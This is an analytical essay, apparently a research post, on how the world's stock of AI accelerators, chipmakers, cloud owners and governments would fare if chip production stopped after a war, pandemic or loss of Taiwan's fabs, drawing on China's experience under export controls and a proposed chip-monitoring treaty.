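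Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar figure of 4 percent under assumptions it called very aggressive. Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, which works out to about 120,000 H100e for Huawei. Huawei's output would then reach around 1 million H100e a year by 2028.

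Huawei has two ways of coping that survivors elsewhere could copy. It uses smaller dies, because a flaw ruins less silicon when the dies are small. If flaws fall at random, the share of perfect dies is:

share without flaws = e^(−flaws per cm² × area in cm²)

If wafers had, for example, 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, 45 percent of dies the size of Huawei's (about 4 cm²) would be flawless, compared with 18 percent of the largest possible dies. A restarted fab would produce many flaws at first, so it would do well to start with small dies.

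Huawei also makes a version of the Ascend 950 that apparently uses ordinary memory, similar to a phone's, instead of HBM. This avoids the scarcest component and some of the difficult packaging, but data moves at only 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. The chip is still good at processing long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. It is much worse at generating answers, because it has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly.

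Fabs that use much older processes could also contribute. Nvidia's V100, the chip in DumpsterCluster, used a 12 nm process, and TSMC and its partners are building a fab for that generation in Dresden. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28 nm chip, and TSMC's first Kumamoto fab produces that generation today. That TPU could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a twentieth of an H100's rate.

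A fab that processed 10,000 wafers a month and got 140 chips like the first TPU from each would make nearly 17 million a year. Counting only arithmetic speed, that is about 800,000 H100e, close to Huawei's whole output in 2026, but the chips would be far less useful in practice. The first TPU could run models but not train them, and its memory was about a hundred times slower than an H100's. Matching one H100's arithmetic would also take about 1,600 watts instead of 700. An engineer starting today could design a better chip for the same fab, but the fab's low transistor density would still limit it.

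AI developers would also face competition for the old fabs. According to Bloomberg, Taiwan has 31 percent of the world's capacity for less advanced chips and China has 32 percent. If both were cut off, the remaining 37 percent would have to supply cars, factories, medical equipment and power grids before AI.

### When new chips would overtake the old

The numbers in this simple model are illustrative. Suppose 10 million H100e survive and 9 percent of what remains fails each year. Nobody makes accelerators for five years, and then production restarts at 1 million H100e a year, slightly more than Huawei makes now, and doubles every year.

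| End of year | Old chips still working | New chips made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 million | 0 |
| 6 | 5.7 million | 1 million |
| 7 | 5.2 million | 3 million |
| 8 | 4.7 million | 7 million |

New chips pass the old ones halfway through year eight. If the gap lasts 15 years instead, only 2.4 million old H100e are left when production restarts, and the new chips overtake them in year 17. In general, with a surviving stock *S*, attrition *a*, a gap of *T* years and first-year output *P*, the crossing comes about *n* years after the restart, where:

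*P* × (2^*n* − 1) = *S* × (1 − *a*)^(*T* + *n*)

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The crossing is the number of years from the catastrophe until new chips outweigh old ones.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value | Crossing | Higher value | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years without production | 5 | 2 | 4.8 years | 15 | 16.6 years |
| First year's output | 1 million | 100,000 | 10.2 years | 10 million | 5.6 years |
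| Surviving stock | 10 million | 1 million | 5.6 years | 40 million | 9.1 years |
| Yearly growth in output | 2-fold | none | 9.2 years | 3-fold | 7.1 years |
| Attrition | 9% | 4% | 8.0 years | 25% | 6.3 years |

The length of the gap has by far the largest effect. Increasing it from 2 to 15 years adds almost 12 years to the time before new chips outweigh surviving ones, while a fortyfold difference in the surviving stock changes that time by three and a half years. Better data on how fast chips fail would hardly change the answer.

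Yearly doubling may be a generous assumption. TSMC's shipments of wafers for AI accelerators will have grown 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82 percent a year, with every supplier in the world operating. Its packaging capacity is growing about 80 percent a year. A damaged industry would probably grow more slowly once it had used up the easy gains from converting existing factories. But even if production didn't grow at all, new chips would outweigh the surviving ones within ten years, because the surviving stock keeps shrinking.

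A government that starts making accelerators early in older fabs can have new chips outweigh the surviving ones as soon as a government that waits for modern fabs. If older fabs began production after two years at only 100,000 H100e a year and doubled their output annually, new chips would overtake after 7.6 years, almost exactly when they do in the original example.

In the chip-supply case, production probably wouldn't stop completely. If 31 million H100e were running at the start and the surviving fabs made a steady 1 million a year, the new chips would outweigh the old after 11 years. At 5 million a year, about a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would take just over four years. The production rate would depend largely on how soon someone outside Taiwan could package the logic dies that fabs in Arizona could already make.

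After a nuclear war, the date when new chips outweigh surviving ones could be a poor guide to how much computing people can run. If electricity limits the number of working accelerators and millions of intact ones sit idle, a new chip adds computing power only if it does more work per watt than the chip it displaces. Chips from a 28 nm fab would not be that efficient. People short of power would have little use for new accelerators until their spares ran out or the grid recovered, and they might use the first restored fabs to make control chips for power stations instead.

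## Would leadership pass from chipmakers to the holders of surviving hardware?

A chipmaker has power over AI because it decides who gets new chips. This power is large while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, since a customer that gets no deliveries quickly falls behind. If the customer starts with a share *s* of all accelerators and the stock grows by a factor *G* each year, then after *n* years:

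share of a customer without new chips = *s* ÷ *G*^*n*

A company with 10 percent of the world's accelerators would have 3.8 percent after one year without deliveries and 1.5 percent after two, while others still received them. If nobody received deliveries, chipmakers could no longer hurt the company by refusing to sell to it. It would keep its 10 percent unless its chips failed at a different rate from everyone else's or somebody seized, repaired or destroyed existing chips.

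A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, comes close to making this argument that leadership would pass to the holders. It suggests in a footnote, as a guess, that if China disabled American fabs during a war and the United States retaliated, perhaps nobody would be making chips, and the larger American stock might then be an advantage. The post treats that stock as one thing, although several parties can have a claim on the same chip.

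### Owning, hosting, using and controlling chips

| Relation to the chips | What it consists of | Example | What remains if contracts and cables fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Legal title, and the right to rent or sell | Amazon at New Carlisle, Indiana | A claim that somebody else has to enforce |
| Hosting | The building, electricity and cooling | A Malaysian company with a data centre | Access to the machines |
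| Using | Computing time, usually over a network | Anthropic at New Carlisle | Only the weights and data stored elsewhere |
| Physically controlling | Being able to guard the machines, switch them on and choose what they run | Site staff, and any army that can enter the building | The hardware, but perhaps not the passwords |

These can be four different parties in four countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report about Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia. A firm called Speedmatrix operated them for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

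Using chips is the weakest of the four positions. In November the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced American chips for "significant" work on behalf of companies headquartered in China. Chinese customers could therefore lose access to the machines even though they stayed in the same buildings and kept working. The owners could look for other customers, and some Asian data centres had already approached American clients by late November.

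Most leading AI developers rely on chips that other companies own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents chips to Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are safer because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips, though other parts of those companies want them too.

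A lab that rents its chips could come out of a catastrophe with the best weights in the world and nothing to run them on. It could still offer those weights to the cloud company that owns the chips. If the company cut off the lab and ran an open model instead, it would give up three to ten months of progress, which limits what the lab could demand for its weights. The lab's staff may give it more leverage, because the company couldn't get their expertise by downloading an open model.

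### Who would gain and who would lose

The table gives rough judgements for each case, based on who has what now.

| Party | Taiwan's fabs lost | Severe pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Gain, since they own most of a stock that can hardly grow | Gain if they can staff their sites | Lose sites in the countries hit, and contact with sites abroad |
| AI labs that rent | Lose bargaining power but keep weights and staff | Depend on their landlords' crews | May survive only as people and files that holders want |
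| Governments with many data centres | Gain, since they can direct how companies use chips | Gain through control of power and essential workers | Gain where the state still works |
| Chip designers such as Nvidia | Lose most sales but keep designs and firmware | Sales pause, then return | Lose sales, though their engineers are valuable |
| Taiwan | Loses most of its influence over AI | Keeps it if enough engineers survive | Loses it if hit or cut off |
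| South Korea | Gains, because it makes most of the memory | Production pauses | Loses if hit |
| Netherlands | Gains, because new fabs need its lithography machines | Keeps its influence, but engineers cannot travel | Loses if Europe is hit |

The argument works best if the chip supply is cut off, and the United States would be the main winner at first. It has the equivalent of about 29 million H100 chips and China has about 4 million, so a complete stop would freeze a US lead of about seven to one. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes leveling the AI playing field as a possible motive for a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Stopping the flow of chips wouldn't do that by itself, and the attraction for China would be that the US lead stopped growing.

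China could then catch up only through its own fabs, which a war would probably disrupt less than Taiwan's, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Huawei could make roughly 1 million H100e a year in 2028 using only Chinese memory. If China made that many each year, the United States made and imported none, and 9 percent of all chips failed annually, China would still need more than twelve years to overtake the United States. Any production at the Arizona fabs would lengthen that time, if someone could package the chips.

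Taiwan's fabs could also survive and change hands. Their new owner would then control the supply of new chips, and the stock of existing chips would matter much less. According to the same post, China would be unlikely to win over TSMC's engineers after a war, and the greater concern is a settlement in which the United States loosened its export controls or gave China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology.

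If the fabs were gone, the surviving parts of the chip industry would become more important. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. A Dutch decision about who gets the next lithography machines would have little effect on AI in the following year, but it could largely determine who has the most chips a decade later. The holders of old chips could therefore be powerful at first, and the makers of chipmaking tools later.

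A pandemic would shift power much less. The fabs would be intact, so chipmakers would regain their influence as their workers returned. Cloud companies would know this, and few would antagonize Nvidia if they expected to need its chips again in a year.

After a nuclear war that disabled the United States and China, AI chips equivalent to about 7 million H100s would be in other countries. Many of them may belong to American companies, which often build data centres abroad. The November rule could raise the American-owned share, because it requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts many buyers with American headquarters. If those headquarters no longer functioned, the host governments would control the chips in practice.

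### How a government could take the chips

A government could take control of chips without moving them. Cloud customers share machines through accounts, so officials could order a cloud company to close one customer's account and open one for a new user, who could start work the same day. If the US government took control of a tenth of the H100e in the United States this way, it would have 2.9 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

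American law gives the government several ways to obtain the use of surviving chips. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put government orders first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Fifth Amendment also lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. The paper puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, compensation for a million H100s would be about $31 billion, and probably much more once nobody could buy replacements.

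Companies can challenge a government seizure while the courts are open. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court overruled him within two months because Congress had not given him that power. Today's cloud companies could bring a similar case after the loss of Taiwan, but they would have much less chance of stopping an emergency government after a nuclear war.

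Foreign owners could lock or wipe their machines remotely before losing contact, a defence the steel companies lacked. A new holder could get ordinary Nvidia servers working again by reinstalling the software, but would have more trouble with Google's TPUs.

Training a large model might require bringing scattered chips together, and finding them would be easier than gathering them. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, because a site with over 100,000 H100e is hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could probably track sites as small as 10,000 H100e. To find smaller sites, officials could use sales records, require owners to report their chips and interview the technicians who build data centres.

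Moving the chips would take longer, mainly because the new site needs power, cooling and a fast network. One common network design connects 65,536 chips with 5,120 switches of 64 ports each and nearly 200,000 cables. Engineers could salvage the switches and cables from the old sites, but they would have to move them along with the chips. It would often make more sense to leave big sites where they are, train across them with methods such as DiLoCo, and move only the small collections of chips.

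A government would therefore gain the most by seizing whole data centres and keeping their staff, because getting a working cluster from a warehouse of loose chips would take much longer.

### China under export controls

China is the closest thing to a real test of AI development on a restricted supply of chips. The United States has limited China's access to advanced accelerators since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rented abroad.

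Smuggling was one of several ways around the shortage, and by Epoch AI's median estimate it supplied about a third of the compute in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged cases that add up to about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90 percent of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server company Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, where reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. A government that wanted to keep its chips at home after a catastrophe would also face smuggling, probably with higher chip prices and fewer customs officers to prevent it.

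Huawei also stockpiled foreign parts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes a "massive failure" of export controls in 2024 to a lack of basic due diligence at TSMC. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the last of the stockpile and some smuggled memory to go into about 430,000 chips in 2026, more than a quarter of Huawei's production. A stockpile like this can support production for only a few years.

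Chinese chips are a poor substitute for Western ones in AI training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years. But these developers will use whatever chips they can get. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

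Even so, Chinese labs have stayed fairly close. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts their best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier, and on one index Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, attributes part of their success to efficiency. With a small share of the world's chips, these labs have been able to follow the leaders closely but not overtake them.

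The shortage shows up more clearly in how much AI the companies can sell. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chips are only part of the explanation, because prices and customers also differ between the two countries. Still, after a catastrophe, a holder with few chips might have nearly the best model but be unable to offer it to many people.

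The gap may now be widening. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November, but one source thought the new rule could delay it until 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI brought out GLM-5.4, which is based on a 750-billion-parameter model that it already had. Survivors might similarly improve an old model if they couldn't train a bigger one.

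Larger companies have problems too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These reports appeared only about a week after the rule took effect, so they are mostly forecasts.

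China probably did better than survivors of a global catastrophe would, because it never stopped getting chips and its electricity, factories and universities were intact. Its developers could also learn from stronger foreign models through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and better safeguards against distillation partly explain Z.AI's delay. If the whole world lost its supply of new chips, there might be no steadily improving models to copy.

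Other differences make the export controls look more harmful than they were. Chinese labs also had less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. China caused some of the shortage itself, because its customs officials at first blocked imports of Nvidia's H200. And China's rivals kept buying new chips, which would be impossible after the loss of the fabs, so a holder with a small stock would at least not see its share shrink every year.

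People who work on the problem tend to blame a shortage of chips. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China’s AI progress". DeepSeek's chief executive has also called limited access the company's biggest challenge. US chip controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, as experts pointed out in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). A country that came out of a catastrophe with few accelerators would have the same motive.

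### What holders would still lack

Chipmakers would keep skills that the holders need. Nvidia's engineers know how its chips fail, and only Nvidia can sign new firmware. But a well-run data centre might lose just 4 to 9 percent of its chips a year, so a large holder could refuse Nvidia's terms for some time. A hidden defect like the one in Titan's resistors would take away that option within months. The ability to restart production is worth more than repairs, because the holders would lead only until somebody made new chips in large numbers. A wise holder might therefore use its computing power, money and political influence to get a share in the new fabs.

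Electricity could be a bigger obstacle, since people may not want to use it for AI. Desalinating seawater takes around 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. With 100 MW, a government could run the equivalent of about 90,000 H100 chips, or it could produce nearly 700 million litres of fresh water a day, enough for almost 14 million people at 50 litres each. Any sensible government would choose the water if its people had no other supply.

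The choice between powering AI and meeting other needs is rarely so stark. A dam may have spare power because its lines to the nearest city are down. Useful AI can also run on fairly little power. About 4,000 American homes use 5 MW, which would be enough to run 4,500 H100e hosting nearly 190 copies of Kimi K3. A health ministry could justify using that much if the models helped doctors or engineers.

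Severe electricity rationing would also reduce the value of a large stock of chips. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and 140 in China. The American lead in data-centre electricity was less than two to one, compared with seven to one in AI chips. If both countries had only a small part of that power left, the United States would have a much smaller lead in chips it could power than in intact chips.

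However, China would get less computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt before cooling. A modern mix of chips gets around 900 per megawatt even with cooling included. Whoever rations the electricity would have to consider efficiency as well as fairness, and might have more say over AI than the owners of the chips.

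A holder of surviving hardware also needs skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so a country could easily have a million accelerators and none of those people. But people can travel, and weights, unlike accelerators, can be copied. Marin trained its 535-billion-weight model with a team of ten, so a small group of the right engineers could make a large difference to a country with idle chips.

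China's experience supports this reply. It has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, but its labs still complain mainly about chips. After a nuclear war, researchers could become the main constraint instead, since there might be millions of idle accelerators and very few people who could use them for research.

Open weights would spread the benefits of AI much more widely than they would spread leadership in developing it. Sixteen H100s can run many good models, though they have too little memory for Kimi K3. But at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most 2026 Claude models, would take them about 500 years. Thousands of towns could each have a useful model, but they would have to pool their hardware to develop the next one.

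### Proposals to settle the question in advance

Some people want governments to bring existing chips under control before any catastrophe. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, which they think could cause human extinction. They start from the premise that the chips already in the world are enough to do dangerous work.

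Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth hunting for even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The figures on training support this. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest they expect intelligence agencies to find, could finish one in roughly 290 days.

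The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what Marin used for its largest model. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of connected chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these groups, move them and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

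Under the agreement, chips in large data centres could stay privately owned, with inspectors monitoring their use. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines to a larger site and use them over a network. They would still own the machines but would not physically control them, so if a catastrophe followed, they would be in the same weak position as a lab that rents its chips.

The limit of 16 H100e would also become less safe over time. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, 16 H100e could do what takes about 1,300 today. The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms too, and it would be hard to relax that restriction while keeping the rest.

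Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips. If countries destroyed the existing stock and the factories, they argue, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's models, and because they thought governments were more likely to accept this. However, a government with a large declared site could then start a forbidden training run very quickly. They admit that no government is currently ready to sign such an agreement.

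If countries did sign, the world's accelerators would be in fewer places when a later war or pandemic struck, and there would be a list of where they were. That would make them easier to requisition and to bomb. One clause would be especially hard for survivors to follow, because it counts broken chips as working until an official certifies their destruction and bars anyone from salvaging their parts without permission.
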